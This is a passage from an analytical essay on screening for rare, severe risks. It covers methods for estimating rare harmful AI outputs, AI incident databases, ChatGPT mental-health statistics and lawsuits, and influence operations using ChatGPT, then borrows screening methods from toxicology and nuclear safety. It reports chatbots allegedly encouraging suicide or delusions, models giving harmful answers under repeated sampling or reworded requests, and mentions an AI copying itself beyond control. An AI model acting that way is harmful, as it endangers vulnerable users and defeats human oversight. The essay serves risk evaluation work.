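The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to measure a probability near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

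This method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only with single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour using only a model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst replies and searches for similar prompts that produce worse ones. It repeats this until some replies show the behaviour of interest. The overall probability is the share of prompts that pass each stage, multiplied together and then by the share of the final group that show the behaviour. If 10% of prompts pass each of three stages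 and 20% of the final group show the behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long replies in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations, and repetitive replies in ten of them. These faults waste computing but are far less serious than helping with a weapon. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the faults occur in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models under the same conditions.

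### Benchmarks cut to a few questions

Researchers have also shortened AI benchmarks, much as others have shortened the PHQ-9. In 2024 the tinyBenchmarks project showed that 100 selected questions could estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points on average. The estimate is useful for tracking general ability, but an average score is little help in finding rare failures.

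Suppose only 14 questions in a benchmark of 14,000 expose a severe fault. A random selection of 100 questions has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Leaving out all 14 changes the overall score by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the normal error of the short version. Choosing questions by how well they distinguish between models could make these 14 more likely to be left out, as happens with rare signs on medical checklists.

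No published study appears to have tested how shortening a safety benchmark affects the detection of rare, severe failures. The nearest evidence is from Angell and colleagues, who varied the number of answers per question. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on single answers, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

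Many of those requests may produce harm only once in thousands of attempts, so the higher figures do not mean that the models usually comply. The extra answers also changed which models looked safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, but it gave them to more once the researchers had collected about 1,000 answers to each request. A company that used one answer per request to decide which of the two to examine further could have picked the wrong one.

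## Harm from AI risks that are not on the tracked lists

Researchers follow up patients whom a medical screen has cleared, but nobody does the same for the risks that AI companies leave off their tracked lists. Evidence on those risks comes mostly from news reports, lawsuits and the companies' own investigations, which can show that a harm happens but rarely how often.

### What incident databases can count

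US law requires airlines to report accidents and other safety incidents. The AI Incident Database is modeled on the resulting records, but AI developers had no such duty when it began, so it covers only "public incidents", meaning those reported in the popular or research press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the database's editors collect cases by hand and that critics think this reliance on the media limits what can be learned from it. The cases vary widely, and early examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest.

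The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to sort news reports. One entry, *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), has an AI-written summary of a propaganda campaign that reached few people. A simple count would give this campaign the same weight as a fatal accident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* partly corrects for this by grading the severity of each case in ten categories of harm.

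Readers can't calculate a rate of harm from any of these collections, because the number of reported cases depends on how often people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. Suppose a database gains 50 chatbot cases one year and 100 the next. If use tripled and journalists reported the same share of cases, the risk per use fell by a third. If use stayed the same and journalists became twice as likely to report such cases, the risk per use didn't change.

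Reporting also differs by type of harm. A bereaved family may go to a lawyer or a newspaper, but someone refused a loan may never learn that an AI system made the decision. According to the AI Incident Database, political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can also affect which incidents news outlets cover.

The published breakdowns by type therefore reflect how much attention each type gets more than how much harm it does. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Of these five, only cyberattacks matches one of OpenAI's tracked categories. MIT's classification has seven broad domains, and OpenAI's three categories fall within two of them, malicious use and the safety of AI systems. OpenAI's list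 has no category for the other five, which are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, how people relate to AI, and social and environmental harm.

### Chatbots and mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. These estimates come closer to a rate than any incident database does. The last column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users reported in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

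| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can greatly change figures this low. For example, if 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of all users.

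The figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and what happens to people afterwards.

OpenAI answered only part of the first question. It estimated that an update in October 2025 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health problems and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not say how common such responses had been or still were. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week still received an unsatisfactory response, that would be 12,000 people a week.

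The company did publish scores on test conversations. It chose difficult ones on purpose, so the scores do not represent ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

Automated graders produced these scores. Psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who is judging.

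OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. By then hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. The model before the update did much worse on the two new subjects than on suicide, which OpenAI already tested for. This is what one would expect if developers improve what they measure, although OpenAI may also have built the new tests around the old model's worst failures.

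### The lawsuits

KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* mentions a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company told the court that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four of them over deaths by suicide.

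Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

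Without accepting any of these claims, OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its software sometimes failed to block content because it rated it as less severe than it was. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the company's plans to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer and to let users add trusted contacts. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

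The courts may establish what happened in particular cases, but the number of lawsuits is a very poor guide to the size of the problem. At the UK suicide rate of 11.4 per 100,000 a year, about 91,000 of any 800 million people would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. If ChatGPT changed that number by 1%, there would be about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either. Only a comparison between similar people who do and don't use chatbots could show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number, and it would have to be enormous to detect a 1% change.

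### Influence operations

Companies can investigate political propaganda in more detail because its operators leave traces in their accounts and publish their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and that its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers responded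 and officials denied them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a comment from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

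The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names. Nearly 100 appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays within one online community, to 6, for a campaign that leads to a change in policy or a call for violence. The table includes two earlier campaigns from 2026. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to* reports the rating for the Chinese one, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* for the one that promoted a fake expert body.

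| Campaign | OpenAI's report | Rating | Signs of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against American data centres | June 2026 | 1 | No meaningful spread |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | August 2026 | Low 3 | Some real audiences on several platforms |
| Iranian social media comments | October 2026 | 2 | Little reaction |
| Iranian articles | October 2026 | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets |
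| Russian Social Research Center | October 2026 | 5 | Press coverage and official denials |

The 5 was the highest rating OpenAI had given any campaign it had disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) had reported no significant increase in the campaigns' audiences due to the company's services. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo warned at the time that campaigns can fail for years and then suddenly break out (Michigan Public, 2024). The 2026 ratings support his warning, though some ratings may be too high. OpenAI notes that operators exaggerate their success to their superiors, and it had rated an earlier Russian campaign 3 partly because of media partnerships that later turned out to be probably fictional.

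A high rating also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion is still in question.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI usually didn't see them use it to create campaign material. The company concluded that both campaigns closely resembled older ones and that AI made some of the work easier. AI may have mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

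### Harms that are too small and harms nobody can measure

OpenAI apparently removed persuasion from its tracked list because the harm was not severe enough. The company has not explained why emotional reliance is not on the list, but the severity criterion is probably the reason there too. Harm of this kind affects people one at a time, so even if there were 900 extra deaths a year, no single conversation would look like a catastrophe. The severity criterion excludes harms that are common enough to study now, and better data could show whether their total is large.

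The measurability criterion leaves out risks such as a nuclear attack made possible by AI, or an AI model that copies itself across the internet beyond anyone's control. Neither has been recorded, but that is weak evidence of safety. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 63%. Earlier models were also less capable, so their record may not apply to current ones. More incident reports would help little, because the first case could be the disaster itself.

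### What experts would put on the list

Expert judgement is one of the few ways to assess risks without a record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

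For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts made one estimate assuming business as usual and another assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

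| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions | On OpenAI's tracked list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Partly |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Mostly, but not nuclear weapons |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | No |

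The lists from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic described earlier have no category for concentration of power either. When all the experts chose their three main concerns from the full set, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked concentration of power, and 22.1% picked large-scale disinformation and surveillance, the three most common choices.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Their severity ranking is broadly consistent with OpenAI's decision to leave overreliance off a list of catastrophic risks. They may be more concerned about it because of something the severity scale doesn't measure, or just because such cases get publicity.

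The probabilities deserve little confidence. The top five risks differ in average severity by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the 95% interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The definition of catastrophe also includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which is far easier to reach because it is only about a third of 1% of annual US economic output. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions and produced estimates for 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The survey supports the claim that experts consider the omitted risks comparable to the tracked ones better than it supports any particular percentage.

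Companies have a reasonable explanation for some of these omissions. They can test whether a model helps someone break into a network, but they can't learn how far AI will concentrate wealth and power by testing a single model. Saeri and colleagues themselves argue that technical safeguards on models can't solve such problems, which they see as matters for competition policy, labour protections and government. A developer would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether its own power had grown too great.

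### How well other policies fill the gap

OpenAI replies that its other policies deal with risks that are not on the tracked list. They do so in both of the documented areas, since the company tests how its models respond to people in distress and investigates and bans propagandists.

The reply holds up fairly well for influence operations. A threshold for persuasive ability would probably not have stopped the Russian campaign, because its operators needed help with paperwork more than with persuasion. Investigators who could see the accounts were better placed to find it, but they found these campaigns late. The earliest known Iranian article appeared in July 2025 and the latest about 15 months later, in October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and outsiders cannot tell how many it missed.

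The reply is less convincing for mental health. OpenAI showed that testing before release was possible when it built the tests, but it introduced those for delusions and emotional reliance only after the product had a huge number of users. The October 2025 announcement also gives no minimum score for releasing a model, whereas a tracked category has a threshold.

These other policies could also help with harms they were not written for. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. The summaries currently cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, two of its three tracked categories.

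## Methods for shortening a screen while keeping severe cases

Designers can keep detecting severe cases without going back to the full instrument. Four of the seven methods below require the designer to know in advance which harms to look for. The other three (a catch-all question, audits, and written triggers for restoring items) can also reveal harms that nobody anticipated.

### Choosing items by expected loss

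Statistical selection drops rare signs because it ignores how much harm a missed case does. A designer can correct this by keeping an item whenever

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that a case involves the harm, d is the added chance that the item leads someone to detect and prevent the harm, L is the loss, and C is the cost of using the item. An item that identifies only cases that another item already identifies has a d close to zero, however serious the harm.

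Suppose a harm occurs in 1 case in 100,000 and would cost $1 billion, and a new question would catch half of the cases that the rest of the screen misses. The question is worth 0.00001 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5,000 per screening. Its cost has to include false alarms. If asking takes $20 of staff time and 1% of harmless cases go on to a $50,000 assessment, the question costs $520 per screening, so it is still well worth keeping.

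Nobody knows these inputs well. If the true probability were 1 in 10 million, the added detection 5% and the loss $100 million, the same question would be worth 50 cents. A designer can still calculate the break-even probability. With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 billion loss, the question pays for itself if the probability is above about 1 in 960,000. It is easier to argue about whether a risk is above or below one in a million than to estimate it exactly.

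Using the middle guess for the probability instead of the average is a mistake. Suppose the designer thinks 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right. The middle figure makes the question worth $500, just below its cost. The average is 3.7 in a million, which makes it worth $1,850. But most of that average comes from the highest guess, so anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can justify almost any question. Designers can limit this problem by requiring a written account of how the harm would come about, and by fixing the number of questions in advance so that they have to weigh candidate questions against each other.

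Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable to decide anything alone, and warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using such limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. A similarly limited role seems right for the formula when choosing screening items. It can't settle close decisions, but it is useful for ranking candidates and for making designers write down how severe each harm is.

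### Override items

An override item triggers a full assessment whenever it is positive, whatever the total score, so a rare sign can stay in the screen even if it doesn't improve that score. The designer lists the severe harms the screen would otherwise miss, picks the sign of each that gives the fewest false alarms, and checks how often harmless cases trigger it. The CHALICE rule for children's head injuries uses suspected abuse as an override item.

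An override item can find severe cases with far fewer extra assessments than lowering the cut-off. In the invented population of 100,000 described at the start, the screen missed 12 people with a rare and severe condition. An override item that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find about ten and require roughly 600 extra assessments. That is one case for every 60 or so assessments, compared with one for every 4,900 when the designer lowered the cut-off.

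False alarms build up as the designer adds items. If each of k independent items wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, together they flag

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Number of override items | Harmless cases flagged if each item flags 1% | If each item flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 3.0% |

The totals are lower if the same cases tend to trigger several items, but a designer who wants ten override items still needs very specific ones. The PERC rule for lung clots, which uses eight less specific signs, cleared fewer than half of the patients in the French trial.

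Override items also miss anyone who doesn't show or report the sign. For example, the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts misses people who have them but don't report them. A negative answer to an override item is therefore a poor reason to lower concern, even though a positive answer should raise it.

### Sorting out dangerous classes first

Some kinds of case are too dangerous or too poorly understood for a short screen, and toxicologists deal with these first. Food contains traces of many chemicals that nobody has tested properly, and a method called the threshold of toxicological concern lets assessors pass a chemical if people eat very little of it. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out how the European Food Safety Authority applies the method.

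The assessor first checks whether toxicity data already exist or the law requires a company to supply some. In either case, the method doesn't apply. Otherwise, the assessor checks the chemical against a list of excluded classes, which includes some very potent causes of cancer, such as aflatoxin-like and N-nitroso substances, as well as steroids and chemicals that build up in the body. Toxicologists often call the most potent of these the "cohort of concern". The assessor applies the thresholds only to chemicals outside the excluded classes.

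| Type of chemical | Daily intake below which harm is unlikely, per kg of body weight |
|---|---|
| May damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 μg |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include some pesticides | 0.3 μg |
| Structure suggests possible toxicity (class III) | 1.5 μg |
| Intermediate structure (class II) | 9 μg |
| Simple structure that the body handles easily (class I) | 30 μg |

An adult weighing 60 kg who takes in 0.6 μg of a chemical a day gets 0.01 μg per kg of body weight. At that dose, an ordinary class III chemical would pass the screen easily, but a chemical that might damage DNA would need a full assessment. An N-nitroso substance would need a full assessment at any dose, because no threshold applies to it.

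The exclusion list also covers whole classes of chemicals for which evidence is lacking. Organosilicon substances are on it because the database used to set the thresholds contains none. Chemicals with missing data therefore get a fuller assessment, which is the reverse of OpenAI's measurability criterion.

The authority later stopped excluding hydrazines, after finding that only 2 of 57 exceeded a cancer risk of one in a million at the strictest threshold. This change saves work on the other 55 but lets through two that are somewhat more dangerous than the method is meant to allow.

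The same approach would have changed how buyers treated the suppliers in the three security incidents described earlier. A buyer could send the full questionnaire to any supplier that can install code on the buyer's computers or hold access tokens for its accounts, even if the supplier stores none of the buyer's data. The drawback is that the buyer has to fully assess every such supplier, including the harmless ones.

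Sorting works only if people can recognise the class at the start. Chemists can usually tell the class from a molecule's structure, though More and colleagues note that different software can put the same chemical in different classes. Doctors can't recognise child abuse or a torn aorta at the start, so they may need a companion screen instead, such as the aortic dissection score.

### A catch-all question that someone must act on

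A screen can end with an open question, such as "Does this case have any risk of serious harm that the questions above did not cover?" Most answers would go unread if nobody had to act on them, so each one goes to a named person, who has a fixed number of days to order a full assessment or write down why none is necessary.

English hospitals began introducing a similar arrangement, Martha's Rule, in 2024. Patients, families and staff who think a patient is getting worse can ask a separate team for an urgent review at any hour, whatever the patient's charts show. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors failed to act on her parents' concerns.

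Reviewing the answers takes little time if few people have something to report. If 3% of 1,000 screenings a year contain an answer and each answer takes 15 minutes to review, the person named to review them would spend seven and a half hours a year doing so, plus the time for any assessments that follow.

The question works only if the person answering it suspects a problem and has a reason to say so. A supplier that wants a contract has little reason to volunteer a weakness, so the buyer's own technical staff should answer as well. Doctors who think they are treating a heart attack will not write "possible aortic dissection". Asking which findings don't fit the expected explanation might work better, because a doctor can notice an odd detail without knowing its cause. People may also learn to type "no" without thinking, which a long run of "no" answers would suggest.

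### A limit on the total risk screened out

Nuclear engineers can't model every hazard to a plant in detail, so they first screen out the minor ones. Their main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of times a year that an accident would badly damage a reactor's fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, allows engineers to drop a hazard that meets the criteria in the commission's standard review plan. They can also drop one based on a calculation that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

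| What engineers want to screen out | Numerical test |
|---|---|
| One hazard, judged by how often it happens | A hazard as severe as the plant's design allows for occurs less than once in 100,000 years, and would then damage the core less than 10% of the time |
| One hazard, judged by its result | Core damage frequency below 1 in a million a year |
| All the minor fire compartments together | Combined core damage frequency below 10% of the total for fires, or below 1% at the strictest level |

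Tests that consider one hazard at a time can miss the combined risk. Thirty hazards that each cause core damage 0.9 times in a million years would all pass, yet together they would cause it 27 times in a million years. The test for fire compartments, the areas into which engineers divide a plant, prevents this by limiting the sum of the risks. Engineers also add the risk from compartments they screened out by calculation back into the plant's total, but not the risk from compartments they dismissed earlier on general grounds.

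The same limit can apply to a questionnaire. Suppose the full instrument covers harms with a total expected loss of 1,000 units, and the designer drops every item that accounts for less than 5 units. If this removes 40 items of 4 units each, the short screen leaves out 160 units, or 16% of the total. With a limit of 10%, the designer has to restore 15 of the items.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *SSG-3 (Rev. 1)* warns of other ways to screen out a severe hazard by mistake. Engineers can split a hazard by size so that they don't dismiss a rare, destructive version along with the common mild ones. But if they split a hazard with a core damage frequency of 5 in a million into ten equal parts, each part falls below the cut-off and they screen out the whole hazard. The guide also tells engineers to consider hazards together, since two that look negligible separately may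 be serious in combination. If a very rare hazard could release a lot of radioactive material, the guide calls for keeping it in the later analysis of releases.

*Screening and Prioritization*, from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, says that thresholds based only on core damage may under-represent hazards to other things, such as spent fuel. The chest-pain score whose outcome leaves out the aorta has the same weakness. An OECD report describes a wide variety of criteria for screening external hazards.

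The limit is harder to apply when the remaining risk is very low. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on nuclear plants, explains that the commission expects stricter cut-offs for safer reactors. For some new designs, the cut-off falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100 million a year, which makes it hard for engineers to dismiss even meteorites. A simple calculation gives about 6 damaging meteorite impacts per 100 million years at any one site, which is above the stricter cut-off.

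Estimates this small extrapolate far beyond the historical record. Fiely and colleagues found no solar flare above the modern maximum in 400 years of observations and estimated the frequency at 0.5/400, or about 1 in 800 a year. By the rule of three, the same record is compatible with a frequency of up to 3/400, six times their estimate.

Five Westinghouse employees propose judging each hazard against a nuclear plant's total risk, and ignoring disasters that would devastate the whole region even if the plant were undamaged. The second proposal is sensible for a meteorite more than a kilometre wide, since a damaged reactor would add little to the death toll. Westinghouse sells reactors and would save money on the analysis, but the problem its employees describe is real.

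### Fukushima and hazards judged too rare

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant lost all six of its outside power lines and 12 of its 13 emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) report in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a tsunami of 6.1 metres. The actual tsunami was about 13 metres high.

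A 1974 catalogue already listed three tsunamis of very high intensity off north-east Japan, in 869, 1605 and 1611. Not all of them would have flooded the plant. But if tsunamis of that size occurred only once every 100,000 years on average, which is the American cut-off for a rare hazard, the chance of even one between 869 and 2011 would have been about 1%.

TEPCO also had a more specific warning. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, Japanese media reported that a 2008 analysis had shown a 10-metre tsunami was possible. TEPCO replied that the analysis was a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The analysts had used the 1896 tsunami from further north because there was no record of one starting off Fukushima.

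TEPCO was right that a model borrowed from elsewhere is weak evidence of what will happen at a particular site. But the lack of a recorded large earthquake on one stretch of a fault is also weak evidence, and TEPCO in effect treated it as proof of safety. When a mistake could cause three reactors to melt down, doubt about the model is a reason to investigate quickly or take cheap precautions.

A tsunami of about the same height hit the Onagawa plant, further up the coast. Onagawa's pre-2011 estimate of tsunami height was 13.6 metres. The plant stood on higher ground and lost only two of its eight generators. The comparison shows that a much better estimate was possible at the time, although two plants are a small sample and hindsight makes the right estimate look obvious.

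A limit on total risk would have helped at Fukushima only if someone had estimated the tsunami risk honestly. The accident was not a case of such a limit failing in use. The Japan Times (2015) quotes the IAEA's finding that a probabilistic assessment had "not fully evaluated" some of the plant's weaknesses. *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015) describes a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. If engineers enter a hazard as 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 1,000, the total will seem acceptable even though it is badly wrong.

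The accident also shows why combinations of failures matter. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years, and all its generators fail in 1 in 10,000 of those cases. If the failures are independent, the plant loses both once in a million years. But if one earthquake can cut the power lines and send a wave over the generators, the failures are not independent, and multiplying the two figures is not valid.

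### Audits of the screened-out group

Auditors can give the full assessment to some of the cases that a screen has passed. This is the only one of the seven methods that directly measures what the screen misses, but random audits need very large numbers. If the miss rate is m and auditors check n cases, the chance of finding at least one miss is

1 − (1 − m)^n

At a miss rate of 1 in 5,000, an audit of 1,000 cases has only an 18% chance of finding at least one miss. Auditors would need to check about 15,000 cases for a 95% chance. If each full assessment costs $2,000, that audit would cost about $30 million.

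Audits are much more likely to find a miss if they favour suspicious cases, such as people who scored just below the cut-off, suppliers with unusually broad access, or forms finished in two minutes. If the miss rate in that group is six times as high, 1,000 audits have a 70% chance of finding a miss. US tax authorities, for example, choose many returns for audit with a scoring formula, but also audit a random sample, partly to keep the formula up to date.

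Auditors still need some random cases, because a targeted audit finds only the problems its designers already suspect. A random sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of revealing a problem that affects 1 case in 50, though it would almost certainly miss one that affects 1 in 5,000.

Auditors who mix targeted and random checks should report the two parts separately, because one unlucky find in the random part can multiply the estimated number of misses. Suppose a screen passes 50,000 cases, of which 5,000 look suspicious, and auditors check 800 of the suspicious cases (16%) and 200 of the rest. Each miss they find among the suspicious cases represents about 6 misses in that group, while each miss they find among the rest represents 225.

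An audit can also miss the same cases as the screen. If a depression screen clears people and auditors then check them only for depression, they will confirm that the screen works but learn nothing about the categories it omits. To find those cases, auditors have to look for any serious harm.

### Written triggers for restoring an item

The reasons for dropping an item can stop being true, so designers can record them when they make the cut, along with the events that would bring the item back, who decides, and a deadline. For example, a buyer that drops a question about data centres in flood zones could agree to restore it if a flood interrupts any supplier's service.

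The IAEA advises engineers to check periodically whether changes around a plant have undermined an earlier decision to screen out a hazard. Its examples include new industrial or military sites within 30 km, new dams upstream and changes in the weather. Near misses elsewhere should also prompt a check. *Why Fukushima was preventable* reports that European countries greatly strengthened their nuclear plants after a flood at a French plant in 1999, and that Japan did not prepare adequately for a loss of power. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the pump house of a nuclear plant in southern India, which shut down safely. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, this incident did not change Japan's approach.

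A single case can justify a large change in the estimated rate of a rare harm. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 95% chance that a harm occurs once in 100,000 screenings and a 5% chance that it occurs once in 1,000. One case then turns up in the first 2,000 screenings. This result is about 14 times as likely under the higher rate, so the designer should raise the probability of the higher rate from 5% to 42%. The expected rate rises from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 2,300.

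Triggers need deadlines because a review can drag on. Japan's regulators revised their earthquake guidelines in 2006 to cover tsunamis and told operators to recheck their plants. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 left the tsunami evaluation for the final version, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes a meeting about a worst-case scenario that regulators and utility officials held four days before the Fukushima disaster. A safer rule would restore the item automatically on a set date unless someone gives a signed reason not to.

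This method is easy to set up, but it often works only after someone has been harmed. For a harm that could kill thousands the first time it occurs, designers have to rely on near misses, experiments and other people's accidents. They may also overreact to the most recent disaster. If items are restored but never removed, the screen keeps growing, so a trigger for restoring an item should come with a test for removing it, like the one toxicologists applied to hydrazines.

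### Alert fatigue

Each of these methods adds work, and enough additions can turn a short screen back into the long form. CAIQ-Lite, for instance, has nearly doubled in length since 2019. Worse, staff could get so used to false alarms that they start to ignore true ones.

The best evidence comes from software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the alert was wrong or the doctor already knew about the risk. But doctors who dismiss 90% of alerts have little time to think about the rest.

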